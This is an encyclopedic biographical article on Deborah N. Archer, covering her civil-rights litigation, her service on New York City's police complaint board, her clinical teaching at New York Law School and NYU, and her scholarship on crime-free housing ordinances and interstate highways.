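# Deborah N. Archer: civil-rights lawyer, law professor and ACLU president

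## Legal training, civil-rights litigation and police oversight

Deborah N. Archer is an American civil-rights lawyer and law professor. As of late 2026, she is president of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a post she has held since February 2021. She is also the Margaret B. Hoppin Professor of Clinical Law and an associate dean at New York University School of Law. She is faculty director of the Community Equity Initiative there, according to the Institute for Public Architecture's *Deborah Archer*. Her scholarship is mainly on race, housing and transport. She practised law for just under six years before becoming a full-time teacher. Later, while teaching, she served for a little over three years on the board that handles civilians' complaints against New York City's police.

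### Rights, liberties and the groups that litigate them

Archer has worked in both civil rights and civil liberties, which American lawyers treat as overlapping bodies of law. She defined the two terms in a conversation with Susan Herman, her predecessor as ACLU president, which Carmichael published in *Meeting the Moment* (2021). In her account, civil liberties are protections against government action, including free speech, religion, privacy and due process (the rule that government must follow fair procedures before taking away someone's life, liberty or property). Civil rights are about equal treatment and equal access in areas such as education, housing, government services and voting.

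Archer uses religion as an example. A school that discriminates against someone because of their religion raises a civil-rights issue, while a government that limits how people may practise their religion raises a civil-liberties issue. The difference is in whether a person objects to being treated worse than others or to a restriction on worship. It doesn't depend on who does the harm, since a public school is also part of government. A single policy can raise both issues, as when a city bans a religious garment and enforces the ban against only one faith.

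The ACLU, founded in 1920, is a national membership organisation that litigates and lobbies on constitutional rights. Archer began her career there as an advocate, then moved to the NAACP Legal Defense and Educational Fund (LDF), which people often confuse with the NAACP, the civil-rights membership organisation from which it grew. Elaine Jones, who led LDF when Archer joined it, explained in a 1996 lecture (Jones 1997, *Civil Rights Law*) that Thurgood Marshall was the NAACP's general counsel when he decided that a separate body should run the legal campaign against segregation. According to Jones, he founded LDF in 1940 as a separate corporation, which also allowed it to be tax-exempt. LDF, which Jones called a nationwide civil-rights law firm, has no members, unlike the ACLU.

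Much of the law that such organisations use concerns discrimination, which a plaintiff can prove in more than one way. One is to show intent, for example that an employer turned someone down because she was Black. Another is to show disparate impact. Under this theory, a neutral rule can be unlawful, even if nobody intended to discriminate, because it burdens a protected group disproportionately without adequate justification. In an employment case, the plaintiff must first show, usually with statistics, that a particular practice screens out one group at a higher rate. The employer must then show that the practice is related to the job and necessary to the business. Even if the employer does so, the plaintiff can win by identifying a less harmful alternative that the employer refused to adopt. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Oral History Project* (2026) describes a typical suit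 against the City of Torrance. The suit alleged that the way the city's fire department recruited, tested and promoted people disproportionately disadvantaged women and members of minority groups.

The disparate-impact theory spares plaintiffs the difficulty of proving intent, but it also brings them less money. The federal statute on damages in employment cases provides compensatory and punitive damages for intentional discrimination and expressly excludes practices that are unlawful only because of their disparate impact.

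That statute was at issue in a lawsuit by Matthew Fogg, a deputy United States marshal who sued over racial discrimination in the Marshals Service. A jury awarded him $4 million, but the trial judge cut the award to $300,000 because he read the statute's cap on damages as applying once to the whole lawsuit. In December 2000 LDF, which did not represent Fogg, supported his appeal with an amicus brief, a written argument filed by someone who is not a party to the case. *Fog v. Reno Brief of Amicus Curiae in Support of Plaintiff-Appellant* (Jones, Shaw and colleagues, 2000) adopted Fogg's statement of the facts and moved directly to the legal argument.

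The statute capped damages "in an action", which can mean either a whole lawsuit or a cause of action, a single legal claim within it. The brief argued that because both readings were plausible, the court should look at what the law's sponsors had told Congress, which was that the cap applied to each cause of action. The argument was hard to win because federal appeals courts in three other circuits had already taken the opposite view. LDF, an outside organisation, still had reason to support Fogg's effort to recover his award, since the ruling could affect every later plaintiff who won on more than one claim. Archer had left LDF a few months before and did not sign this brief, though she later filed many of her own as a professor.

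### Hartford, Smith College and Yale

Archer is the daughter of Jamaican immigrants and grew up in and around Hartford, Connecticut. Her family moved to the suburb of Windsor, where they were one of three Black families. "Our neighbors weren't happy about that," she said in a public conversation at Smith College, adding that they reminded the family of it as often as they could (*Fighting for Our Place*, in the student newspaper The Sophian). She told Southgate (2019), in *I’ve Picked A Lane. It’s Racial Justice*, that during her childhood someone spray-painted "KKK" on the side of the family's house and on their car.

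Archer was the first in her family to graduate from college. At Smith, a women's college in Massachusetts, she needed substantial scholarship support, which she has said often fell short. In the autumn of her first year, someone pushed a note under her door that called her a racial slur and told her to go home. The college brought in handwriting experts but never proved who had written it. Archer told Southgate she was surprised that this happened in a house where she had felt safe, but not by the note itself, given what she had seen in Hartford. She credits friends, her head resident and the college's response with helping her stay, and says she resolved never to let another person's bias deny her an opportunity.

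These stories are more about belonging than about law. No judge or lawyer appears in them, and Archer does not claim that a particular incident sent her to law school. She comes closest in an interview with Dellecese (2022), *Smith Medalist Deborah N. Archer ’93*, where she describes her life's mission as fighting the "racism and classism" that made life so difficult for her parents. Her first job as an advocate also concerned race and poverty together. All three interviews date from 2019 or later, when she was already well known for this work, so they are better evidence of how she understands her career than of what started it.

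Archer's 2021 curriculum vitae lists a bachelor's degree in government from Smith, cum laude, in May 1993, and a law degree from Yale in June 1996. At Yale she won the Charles G. Albom Prize for appellate advocacy, the skill of arguing before courts that review trial judges' decisions. She sat on the board of the school's moot court, where students argue mock appeals, and worked as an editor on two journals. She was also student director of a law-school clinic called Advocacy for People with Disabilities, seven years before she began to teach in a clinic.

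From September 1996 to September 1997 Archer was back in Hartford, clerking for Judge Alvin W. Thompson of the federal district court in Connecticut. A law clerk is a judge's legal assistant, usually for a year or two. Archer researched and drafted orders and dispositive rulings, which end a case or a claim, and assisted the judge at hearings, trials and sentencings. Clerking is useful preparation for someone who means to litigate, because a clerk reads many lawyers' arguments and sees which ones persuade the judge.

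### Practice, 1997 to 2003

After the clerkship, Archer became the Marvin M. Karpatkin Fellow at the ACLU's foundation in New York, a one-year post that ran to August 1998. She worked on what she calls complex litigation about race and poverty, in federal and state courts at every level. Her work included discovery, in which the two sides exchange evidence, as well as settlement talks, written motions and trial. She also ran the internship programme. Two decades later, when critics suggested that the ACLU had drifted from free speech towards racial justice, she told Herman that the organisation already cared about the Reconstruction amendments in 1997, when her fellowship began. Those three amendments, adopted after the Civil War, abolished slavery, promised equal protection of the laws and barred racial discrimination in voting.

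In September 1998 she moved to LDF as assistant counsel and stayed for two years. (This title comes from her curriculum vitae, a better authority than Justia's *Deborah Nicole Archer*, an entry in an online directory of lawyers, which has "Associate Counsel".) She handled trials and appeals in employment discrimination, voting rights and educational equity. Her educational equity work covered school desegregation and affirmative action in higher education, according to Open to Debate's *Deborah Archer*, a speaker's biography from her years at New York Law School.

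The record gives these fields of law but not the cases Archer worked on. Her curriculum vitae names the Supreme Court cases in which she later filed amicus briefs, but no cases from her years at the ACLU or LDF, and no court opinion or LDF filing has turned up that lists her as counsel. These gaps are weak evidence about how much she did. LDF cautions in *LDF’s archival records* that its online archive does not hold the entire legal record of every case, and a lawyer two or three years out of law school may draft much that other people sign. Archer told Dellecese that she had "led litigation and advocacy" against racism in elections, education, public works and employment across the country. She was describing her whole career, including her years as a clinic director, and no public record shows how much of that work she led in her twenties.

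One LDF case from those years, *Wooden v. Board of Regents*, shows what the work was like. Two applicants whom the University of Georgia had turned down argued that its policy of giving some preference to minority applicants was unlawful race discrimination. Other plaintiffs challenged the way Georgia ran its three historically Black public colleges. LDF's clients, who included the Georgia NAACP and a number of Black students, asked to join the case on the side of the state, which was the defendant. Dious, Clark and colleagues (2000), in *Wooden v. Board of Regents of the University System of Georgia*, explained why they did not trust the state to defend itself. Georgia's attorney general was the university's only lawyer, and before the suit he had publicly advised it to stop considering race altogether. The court let the students and organisations join as full parties.

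They then challenged the plaintiffs' standing, which they considered the suit's weakest point. A plaintiff in federal court must show a concrete injury that the defendant caused and that the court can remedy. A statistician for LDF's side, who had analysed the university's admissions database, testified that neither applicant would have got in even if the university had ranked candidates strictly by an academic index. If he was right, the racial preference had not caused their rejection. The district court ruled against five of the six remaining plaintiffs for lack of standing and refused to let the case proceed as a class action. It reinstated that judgment in the summer of 2000 after further argument, and the plaintiffs appealed.

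So the admissions policy survived that round without any ruling, for those five plaintiffs, on whether it was lawful. Civil-rights cases are often decided on procedure and statistics, leaving the constitutional question unresolved. The district court ruled in 1999 and 2000, while Archer worked at LDF, and the case was in one of her fields. But the brief's full list of lawyers in the case, several of them from LDF, does not include her, so the case is evidence about her employer rather than about her.

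In September 2000 she became a litigation associate at Simpson Thacher & Bartlett, a large commercial firm in New York, where she stayed until June 2003. Her curriculum vitae has only one line about the job, which states that she took part in all aspects of litigation. It was her longest post in practice, nearly as long as her ACLU and LDF years together, which does not quite fit the claim in Southgate's profile that she had focused on racial justice from the minute she left Yale. Archer has said little in public about the work. She told Southgate that at "a fairly conservative law firm" (Simpson Thacher is the only firm on her curriculum vitae) it was a big step for her to stop straightening her hair and wear it naturally. She used the story to distinguish diversity from inclusion, since an institution can hire a Black lawyer and still expect her to hide part of who she is.

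### The Civilian Complaint Review Board

Archer left the firm in 2003 to teach at New York Law School. While a professor there, she served from October 2014 to December 2017 on New York City's Civilian Complaint Review Board, an agency outside the police department. She describes it as the oldest and largest civilian police oversight agency in the United States.

The board takes four kinds of complaints against the city's police officers: excessive or unnecessary force, abuse of authority, discourtesy, and offensive language. Some complaints go to mediation, in which the complainant and the officer discuss the matter with a neutral third party. In others, the board investigates, makes findings about what the officer did, and recommends action. The police commissioner decides on discipline and can depart from the board's recommendations.

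This kind of authority is unfamiliar to a litigator. A court that finds a violation can order a remedy, while the board has to persuade the head of the department whose officers it has investigated. But the board can review conduct that seldom gets to court, such as an officer's rudeness. Few people would sue over that and few lawyers would take the case, but filing a complaint with the board requires little of the complainant.

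Archer was acting chair twice, from April to August 2016 and from August to December 2017, the second time after the chairwoman, Maya Wiley, stepped down. Some later biographies call her the board's chair, which slightly overstates her role because she was filling a vacancy and served less than a year in total. Her curriculum vitae lists no specific investigation, report or rule change from either period.

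In 2018 she was also a commissioner on the New York City Charter Revision Commission, a temporary body that reviews the city's basic governing law and puts proposed amendments to the voters.

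## Teaching civil-rights law at New York Law School and NYU

Archer taught at New York Law School from July 2003 until July 2018, when she moved to the law school of New York University (NYU), a separate institution. At both schools she has taught mainly in clinics, courses in which students represent real clients under a professor's supervision. She has done much of her own legal work since 2003 through these clinics, so her teaching is hard to separate from her advocacy.

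### How a live-client clinic works

Court rules across the United States let law students handle cases if a licensed lawyer supervises them and takes responsibility for the work. NYU Law's *Civil Rights and Racial Justice Clinic*, the course page for Archer's clinic, describes a year-long class of up to eight second- and third-year students. It carries 14 credits, about half of what a student takes in a year, with ten for casework and four for a seminar. The school is not offering the clinic in 2026–27.

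Applicants to Archer's clinic send a résumé and a transcript, and she interviews some of them. Other clinics fill their places by lottery or open registration, according to *Student Enrollment*, a guide for clinic teachers. The guide suggests that teachers consider how difficult the clinic's work is and how many students they can reasonably supervise.

The clinic then needs clients. According to a companion guide, *Client Selection and Intake*, some clinics let students help choose them, while others leave the decision to the faculty. Archer's NYU clinic has represented individual plaintiffs in discrimination cases, but it has often worked with or for a large civil-rights organisation. That organisation may have found the problem and the people affected before any student hears of it.

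Students interview the client, investigate the facts, research the law and draft documents. They meet their supervisor regularly (weekly, in the clinic Archer taught at New York Law School) to review their work and decide what to do next. Many clinical teachers try to ask questions in these meetings instead of giving answers, so that the students make the decisions. The seminar runs alongside the casework. At NYU it covers the law at issue in the students' cases, litigation skills, ethics and the political setting of civil-rights work, according to an earlier NYU Law course page.

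### New York Law School, 2003 to 2018

Archer started as an associate professor and became a full professor in June 2007. She taught clinics in civil rights, special education, education reform, poverty law and food equity, which concerns unequal access to affordable, healthy food. She also taught conventional courses, including civil procedure and anti-discrimination law. She drew on some of the clinic subjects for a book on special-education law, written with Richard Marsico, and an article on food justice, written with Tamara Belinfanti.

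In July 2008 Archer founded the Racial Justice Project, a legal advocacy programme that represented people who had been denied their rights because of race and tried to raise public awareness of racial injustice. During that autumn's presidential election, she had students work on voting-rights cases for victims of Hurricane Katrina, according to NYU Law's *Introducing Deborah Archer*. The storm had displaced many people three years earlier, and voters who have lost their homes may have trouble proving where they are entitled to vote.

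Archer ran the Project for ten years while holding several other jobs at the school. From August 2012 to June 2015 she was associate dean for academic affairs and student engagement. In that role she was the school's chief academic officer and oversaw the registrar and academic advising. In July 2014 she founded the Impact Center for Public Interest Law, which she co-directed. NYU Law (2018) describes the Center as using law and legal education to advance social justice. She then served for fourteen months as the school's first dean of diversity and inclusion, and for part of that time, in 2016, she was also acting chair of the city's police-complaints board.

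### Briefs to the Supreme Court

Amicus briefs fit a clinic's schedule because they have fixed deadlines and need no witnesses, and students can finish one within a term. Archer's CV lists nine that she filed in the Supreme Court between 2009 and 2020, the first seven while she was on the faculty of New York Law School. Her students there helped draft her brief in the second Fisher case.

| Case | Brief | Filed for | What the Court decided |
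|---|---|---|---|
| Ricci v. DeStefano | 2009 | Racial Justice Project | 5–4: New Haven broke the law by discarding a promotion exam because of its racial results |
| Fisher v. University of Texas (first case) | 2012 | National Black Law Students Association | 7–1: the lower court had to review the university's use of race more strictly |
| Shelby County v. Holder | 2013 | Congressman John Lewis | 5–4: the formula behind federal approval of election changes was unconstitutional |
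| Texas Department of Housing v. Inclusive Communities Project | 2014 | National Black Law Students Association | 5–4: plaintiffs can bring disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act |
| Fisher v. University of Texas (second case) | 2015 | Racial Justice Project | 4–3: the university's admissions policy was lawful |
| Buck v. Davis | 2016 | National Black Law Students Association | 6–2: a death-row prisoner could reopen his case because his own lawyer had called an expert who linked race to violence |
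| Husted v. A. Philip Randolph Institute | 2017 | VoteVets Action Fund | 5–4: Ohio could use a failure to vote as the trigger for removing people from its rolls |
| Department of Commerce v. New York | 2019 | Four education and civil-rights groups | 5–4: the government had given a contrived reason for asking about citizenship in the census |
| Edwards v. Vannoy | 2020 | Three university centres, including one at NYU | 6–3: the rule that juries must be unanimous did not reopen old convictions |

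The client's identity can matter a lot in an amicus brief, because the parties have usually covered the main legal arguments already. John Lewis helped lead the 1965 march at Selma, Alabama, where state troopers fractured his skull. Congress passed the Voting Rights Act a few months later. Section 5 required certain states and counties to get federal approval before changing their election rules, and Shelby County, Alabama, wanted the Court to end the requirement. The Court struck down the formula that selected those places, so Section 5 no longer applied anywhere.

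In 2010, Archer filed a brief in a federal appeals court for veterans of the civil-rights movement, including Andrew Young and Fred Shuttlesworth. John Hithon, a Black employee of Tyson Foods in Alabama, had brought the case. A white manager who passed him over for promotion had called him "boy", and the judges had to decide whether the word was evidence of racial bias. Archer's clients had lived under segregation and could speak with authority about how white Southerners had used the word. The court ruled against Hithon in 2010 and reversed itself the next year, though this does not show that the brief changed the judges' minds.

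Ricci shows the dispute in these cases most clearly. New Haven, Connecticut, gave its firefighters an exam for promotion, and the results would have left no Black candidate eligible for the posts then open. Fearing a disparate-impact suit, the city threw the results out. White and Hispanic firefighters who had done well sued the city for intentional discrimination. The Court agreed that discarding the results was a decision based on race. It held that an employer could make such a decision only with strong evidence that it would otherwise lose a disparate-impact case, and that New Haven lacked that evidence.

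The ruling put employers in an awkward position because they must pay attention to racial results under disparate-impact law but can be liable for intentional discrimination if they act on them. Archer (2013), in *There Is No Santa Claus*, criticised the majority for treating the city's concern about disparate impact as evidence of discriminatory intent. She also thought the majority had considered the dispute in isolation from the long history of discrimination against Black firefighters. The majority maintained that people who had studied for and passed the exam had rights too, whatever the department's history.

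Archer argued some of the same questions in public. The National Jurist published her article in favour of race-conscious admissions on 10 October 2012, the day the Supreme Court heard the first Fisher case, and The Huffington Post published her piece on voting rights the day before the Court heard Shelby County. In a 2016 public debate, she and the constitutional scholar Erwin Chemerinsky defended racial preferences in state university admissions.

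The table is not a record of her wins and losses, because a court may rule the way a group argued without being influenced by its brief. Dozens of groups filed briefs in the Fisher cases alone. Some victories were also short-lived. In 2023 the Court effectively ended the kind of race-conscious admissions it had allowed in the second Fisher case.

### NYU from 2017

Archer led NYU's one-term Civil Rights Clinic as a visiting faculty member in autumn 2017. The school extended the clinic to a full year when she joined as an associate professor of clinical law in 2018. She became a full professor in December 2020 and won the school's Podell Distinguished Teaching Award in 2021.

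In February 2019 she also became co-faculty director of the Center on Race, Inequality, and the Law, alongside its founding director, Anthony Thompson, according to NYU Law's *Deborah Archer named co-faculty director of Center*. The Center brings together students, scholars, practising lawyers and community members through lectures, symposia, research and advocacy. It also files its own briefs and was one of Archer's three clients in Edwards. She appears to no longer hold the post, since NYU Law's *Clinical Developments* (2023) omits it from its list of her positions.

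In summer 2021 Archer became a co-director of the Arthur Garfield Hays Civil Liberties Program, which dates from 1958. It gives fellowships to third-year students, who discuss their projects in a seminar. Fellows work under lawyers at public-interest organisations, whereas clinic students work mainly under a professor. NYU Law's *Deborah Archer named co-director of the Hays Program* mentions fellows who helped to provide free representation to detained immigrants and others who researched laws that would let app-based drivers bargain collectively.

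Archer took charge of all NYU's clinical programmes as associate dean in January 2023. According to NYU Law, more than 500 students a year were then enrolling in clinics and externships (placements with outside employers). That May the Clinical Legal Education Association gave her its Outstanding Advocate for Clinical Teachers Award. Her changes include "labs", four-credit courses that teach skills such as coalition-building and community organising across several fields of law. Archer planned to teach the first lab, on community equity, in autumn 2024. Grambush, in *Broader Horizons*, lists the effects of AI and other technology on vulnerable communities among the possible lab themes.

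### A road through Sandridge

The best-documented matter from her NYU clinic began in Conway, South Carolina. In 2019 the residents of Sandridge, a Black neighbourhood dating from the nineteenth century, learned that the state and county planned a four-lane road through it, which they expected to cut them off from their churches and grocery store. They went to the South Carolina conference of the NAACP, which asked the clinic for help in 2021 and became its client. NYU Law's *Route to Justice* reports that the road would displace at least six families and alternative routes would have run through mostly white communities.

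The students filed a complaint with the Federal Highway Administration under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which forbids discrimination by anyone who receives federal money. The Supreme Court ruled in 2001 that private plaintiffs can sue under Title VI only over intentional discrimination, but an agency could also investigate a project's disparate impact. If the agency found discrimination, it could withdraw the state's funding.

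The agency at first rejected the complaint, saying it had no jurisdiction. The students appealed and showed how federal money was making the road possible, and in January 2023 the agency agreed to investigate. Archer calls that a rare achievement and says advocates elsewhere have asked the clinic how it succeeded.

The clinic also helped prompt a separate inquiry by the Army Corps of Engineers. The road would fill in wetlands in an area that already flooded, so construction could not begin without a Corps permit. In November 2023 four students travelled to Conway to hold a town-hall meeting. They gave out postcards for residents to send to the federal agencies and met a local reporter. Both investigations were still open in January 2024. By then the clinic had not obtained a finding of discrimination or stopped the road.

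### What Archer wants students to learn

Archer's essay on Santa Claus begins with her supervision meetings with two white students who were representing the only Black supervisor at a small company. His new white manager had begun reprimanding him for minor infractions that white employees had committed for years without consequence. The students noticed that nobody had used a racial slur and that the manager had followed the company's procedures. They proposed theories of the case that left race out, and seemed irritated when the client rejected them. They told Archer they would be embarrassed to argue race before a judge.

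Courts have long accepted unequal treatment of comparable employees as evidence of discrimination, so the students were asking for more proof than the law requires. A clearer example came from a Southern school-desegregation suit dating from the 1960s, in which the clinic was co-counsel for Black families. Archer took students to see the schools, and those that Black children attended were plainly worse off. The students were outraged at the conditions but doubted that race still explained them, because no current board member had shown any racial hostility. They suggested that Black parents should speak up more. Yet they knew that the families did not have to prove intent. Because the district had once segregated its schools by law, it had to show that the remaining disparities did not result from that segregation.

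Archer had used readings and exercises to prepare the students for cultural differences between lawyer and client, and they had said the right things in class. She concluded that this training was too gentle because it teaches students to notice their assumptions without requiring them to give any up. She proposes "immersion lawyering", in which students study the history and social science of racial discrimination and learn about their clients' lives in much more depth. She also argues that teachers should drop their non-directive approach when students explain race away.

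Archer's evidence is the teacher's recollection of two cases, without the clients' accounts or any test of the new method. She is surely right that a lawyer who privately disbelieves her client will overlook arguments. But lawyers also have to warn clients when a claim looks weak, and a student who has learned that doubt about race is a failing may find that harder. Archer accepts that a race-neutral theory is not wrong in itself, but she objects that these students chose one before considering the alternative.

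One response would be to admit only students who already see race as their clients do. Archer wrote about clinic admissions in *Open to Justice*, which NYU Law (2017) published in the *Clinical Law Review*. According to its subtitle, the article is about the importance of student selection decisions. In a clinic with eight places, those decisions determine which students get practice in this kind of law and who represents the clients. *Who Gets Through the Door*, a more recent British work, distinguishes unfairness in choosing among applicants from unfairness in who applies. If the problem is who applies, a fairer interview will do little, and clinics would do better to hold information sessions and rewrite application forms that seem aimed at a particular type of student.

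Her third article on the subject, *Political Lawyering for the 21st Century* (Archer, 2019), is about the kind of work students should do once they are in. Archer argues that law schools fail to prepare students for large, interlocking social problems, and that clinics, though the best remedy available, often teach too narrowly. She wants clinics to teach a wide range of advocacy strategies, of which the postcards and the meeting with a reporter in Conway are examples. In 2021, the Association of American Law Schools gave her the Stephen Ellmann Memorial Clinical Scholarship Award.

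### Large cases and small ones

Many clinical teachers would object that this approach gives students too little to do. In one term, a student on an eviction case can interview the client, plan the defence, question the witnesses and perhaps see the result. A reform case may take years and involve several organisations with experienced lawyers. A student who joins for two terms may spend them on research for a strategy that somebody else chose. Teachers who prefer large cases answer that students see things they would not see in an eviction case, such as how lawyers assemble a team, choose a court and combine a lawsuit with lobbying.

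Archer's main argument is about what the cases achieve. In *Introduction to the Symposium* (2023), she grants that an individual case "means everything" to the tenant who keeps her home. But she says that such cases seldom change the system that produces illegal evictions, and that a clinic that challenges school suspensions one at a time leaves segregated and underfunded schools as they were. This is a good reason for somebody to bring large cases, but it does not show that students learn more from them.

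She came closer to addressing the objection in 2024, when she told Grambush that NYU's clinic students are "not just aides for big litigation". She said they help drive the strategy and in some cases work independently with their own clients, under supervision. She was speaking as head of the programme, in the school's own magazine, but the Sandridge case partly supports her account. Students wrote the appeal that reversed the agency's decision, and others ran a public meeting. One of them, Mariana Lopez, said that her earlier course on civil-rights law had not taught her how to apply it. But the four students who went to Conway in 2023 joined the clinic after the case began and left before it ended.

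The desegregation case is less favourable to Archer. When asking the students questions did not work, she told them what she thought the case was about and took a central part in drafting the plan. That may well have been right for the families, but it deprived the students of the kind of decision that defenders of small cases want them to make.

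## Scholarship on race, housing and highways

Much of Archer's research is about situations like her clinic's desegregation case, in which no current official had shown racial hostility. She argues that rules and structures that look neutral can keep people segregated long after open discrimination becomes illegal, whatever current officials think about race. *Crime-Free Ordinances Perpetuate Racial Segregation in Housing* (Archer, 2020) applies this argument to local government. The law forbids openly discriminatory housing rules, but many cities have policies that shut people with police or court records out of mostly white communities. Her other main example is the interstate highway system.

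### How a police contact becomes an eviction

A crime-free housing ordinance is a local law that pushes or requires landlords to exclude or evict tenants over contact with the police or the criminal courts. The idea came from a police officer in Mesa, Arizona, who founded the International Crime Free Association in 1992. The association supplies cities with training courses and a model lease clause. By its count, nearly 2,000 cities in 48 states have adopted its programme for apartment buildings.

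Archer (2019), in *The New Housing Segregation*, examines Faribault, Minnesota, which had one of the harshest crime-free housing ordinances. Under the ordinance, which took effect in 2015, landlords needed a city licence to rent out a home. To keep it, they had to run criminal background checks on adult applicants and put a crime-free clause in every new or renewed lease. The clause covered illegal activity on or near the premises by the tenant, anyone in the household or a guest. If the police decided that someone had broken the rules, even without an arrest or a conviction, the landlord had to end the tenancy of everyone in the home and could not rent to any of them for a year. A landlord who failed to pursue the eviction could lose the licence.

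Orlando, Florida, made its programme voluntary, but the police gave participating landlords access to a database of arrests and a list of renters who had already been evicted. Landlords evicted about 1,400 renters under the programme between 2009 and 2014. One was Leroy Ebanks, aged 21, whom the police questioned about a car break-in he denied any part in. They found that he had two earlier arrests and no convictions, and told the managers of his building, who immediately began eviction proceedings.

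This exchange of information causes racial disparities in policing to produce disparities in housing. In 2013, Black people were about 12% of the American population and 28% of those arrested. A landlord who treats all arrest records alike will therefore reject or evict Black tenants at a higher rate, even without considering race. Archer expects many of these tenants to end up in poor, mostly Black neighbourhoods nearby, so that one town's ordinance increases segregation in the next town too.

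She also suspects that some cities intended this. Faribault's Black population, almost entirely Somali immigrants and refugees, grew by 214% between 2000 and 2010. Residents complained of more drug activity and theft downtown, but the police said their records showed no increase. The police chief attributed the trouble largely to cultural differences in how Somali residents used public space. Archer acknowledges in a footnote that cities where white people are a minority, such as Savannah and Dallas, have adopted similar programmes, so hostility to newcomers can't be the whole explanation. She discloses that she helped develop a lawsuit against Faribault. The city settled it in 2022 and agreed to change the ordinance.

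### A claim on behalf of the whole community

Archer proposes the Fair Housing Act of 1968 as a remedy. Plaintiffs who bring an equal-protection claim under the Constitution must prove that a city meant to discriminate, but the Act allows two kinds of claim that do not require this proof. One is a disparate-impact claim, which the Supreme Court approved in 2015 in the Texas case where Archer had filed a brief. The other is a less common "segregative effects" claim, in which the plaintiff shows that a policy creates, increases, reinforces or perpetuates segregated housing.

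A 1970s case shows why a claim that a policy perpetuates segregation can succeed where a disparate-impact claim fails. A developer wanted to build subsidised housing in Arlington Heights, a Chicago suburb where 27 of the 64,000 residents were Black, and the village refused to rezone the land. About 60% of the Chicago-area residents who qualified for such housing were white, so the refusal hurt more white people than Black people, and the appeals court considered the disparate-impact argument relatively weak. But it held that the village could still have broken the law by keeping itself almost entirely white.

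In 2013 the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) set out a single test for both claims. It has the same three steps as a disparate-impact case about employment: proof of the harmful effect, the defendant's justification, and the search for a less discriminatory alternative. Under HUD's test, the city must show that its policy is necessary to achieve a substantial, legitimate and non-discriminatory interest.

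Archer accepts that safety is a legitimate interest but thinks cities would struggle to prove that these ordinances are necessary. An arrest shows only suspicion, and an old conviction may be a poor guide to the risk a tenant poses today. She suggests that a city could instead require a conviction, limit how far back landlords look, have them assess each applicant individually, and stop punishing tenants for crimes they knew nothing about.

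Archer is too optimistic in thinking that plaintiffs would probably pass the first part of the test. Most of her figures are national, and she concedes that courts usually want local ones. Most earlier segregative-effects cases were about housing that a town had refused to allow, so a court could estimate who would have moved in. Tenants challenging an ordinance would instead have to show that it changed the town's racial makeup, separately from rents, jobs and everything else that affects where people live.

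### Testing the ordinances in California

Archer wrote in 2019 that there was no evidence that these ordinances reduce crime. Researchers at RAND, a policy research organisation, have since looked for such evidence in California. One in five of the state's municipalities had a crime-free policy in 2019, and about 4.5 million renters lived under one, according to the National Low Income Housing Coalition, an advocacy group, in *Crime-Free Housing Policies in California Associated with Significant Increases in Executed Evictions* (2024). The RAND researchers studied policies in all 482 municipalities, obtained eviction records from sheriffs' offices and interviewed people, according to CLPHA, an association of public housing authorities.

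RAND (2023) compared crime from 2009 to 2019 in 34 cities that had the policies and in Californian cities that did not. The trends were similar, and the researchers found no statistically significant effect on overall crime, violent crime or burglary. With a sample of 34 cities, they could have missed a small effect, but they found no sign of the noticeable improvement in safety that supporters of the policies promise.

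The policies did increase evictions. RAND's *California Just Banned 'Crime-Free' Housing. Here's Why Other States Should Too* (2024) reports that city blocks with certified crime-free apartments had 21% more evictions than blocks without them. NLIHC puts the figure at nearly 25% in its summary of an article in the journal Cityscape. That article uses spatial first differences, a method that compares each block with the one next to it, on the assumption that neighbouring blocks are otherwise much alike. The estimate could be too high if certified buildings already housed more people at risk of eviction than the buildings next door. But the article counts only formal lockouts, so it misses tenants who moved out after a warning.

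The Cityscape article also found that blocks with certified housing tended to have more Black, Latino and lower-income residents. This supports Archer's view of who is likely to be evicted, but it fits less well with her account of white communities keeping others out, unless those blocks were mainly in white cities. The eviction figures do not show where the tenants went. Her prediction about evictions has held up well, but her larger claim about segregation remains mostly untested.

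California passed a law in 2023 that stops cities from enforcing crime-free policies. The city of Hesperia had already dropped its mandatory evictions in 2017 after being threatened with a lawsuit. Archer cites this as evidence that a threat can be enough, but the Justice Department still sued Hesperia two years later.

### Interstate 95 and Overtown

In 1956 Congress provided $26 billion for 41,000 miles of interstate highways, and the federal government paid 90% of the cost. Federal highway building displaced more than 475,000 households, according to the Department of Transportation. *White Men’s Roads Through Black Men’s Homes* (Archer, 2020) takes its title from the slogan of a coalition that fought highways in Washington, D.C. The Law and Society Association gave the article an honourable mention for its John Hope Franklin Prize in 2021.

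Her fullest example is Overtown in Miami, a Black neighbourhood once called the Harlem of the South. By 1930, racial zoning had concentrated much of the city's Black population there, next to a small downtown that white business leaders wanted to expand. In 1936 the county planning board proposed a "negro resettlement plan" that would have moved Overtown's residents to farmland on the edge of the city. The plan failed, but the highway programme later gave local leaders federal money and a reason to take the land. The historian Raymond Mohl, one of Archer's main sources on Miami, found that a 1955 city plan had routed the expressway largely along a railway corridor. The state's consultants moved the route into Overtown in 1956.

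The city's slum clearance department estimated in 1957 that 5,700 people would lose their homes to the highway, and by 1959 the county's estimate was 10,000. The local Urban League, a Black civic organisation, had commended the highway plan as necessary for the city's progress but urged the authorities to prepare for the people they would displace. The authorities built very little replacement housing. A single interchange took up about forty blocks, including the Black business district and the homes of some 10,000 people.

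Nearly 40,000 Black people lived in Overtown before the highway and about 8,000 afterwards. The interchange can't account for all of that decline, and Archer notes that the city and county also took large areas for car parks and offices. Families displaced by the road had to look for housing in the few other areas open to them, which were already crowded, and the people who stayed lost their shops and many of their neighbours. Archer adds that land values in such neighbourhoods often collapsed as soon as officials announced a route, before the state had bought the property.

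### Racial intent or cheap land?

Archer writes that the destruction of Black neighbourhoods was "by design". García (2026), in *The Interstates Did Not Need Villains; They Had Criteria*, argues instead that planners looked for routes that were cheap to build, carried the most traffic and got people from the suburbs to the centre quickly. The cheapest land was in old, dense, poor neighbourhoods, where residents also had the least power to resist. In this account, planners in dozens of cities could have made similar choices without any of them intending to harm Black people.

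This explains why the pattern was so widespread, but not the best-documented cases in Archer's article. Birmingham, Alabama, enforced racial zoning until a federal appeals court struck it down in 1950. In 1957 white residents of the College Hills neighbourhood asked the city for a new dividing line, and the mayor and commissioners promised to explore every possible way to help them. Interstate 59 then followed 11th Avenue, the old zoning boundary. Atlanta's city planners acknowledged in a 1960 report that there had been an "understanding" that Interstate 20 would separate the white and Black communities, and they refused to let Black developers build on the white side.

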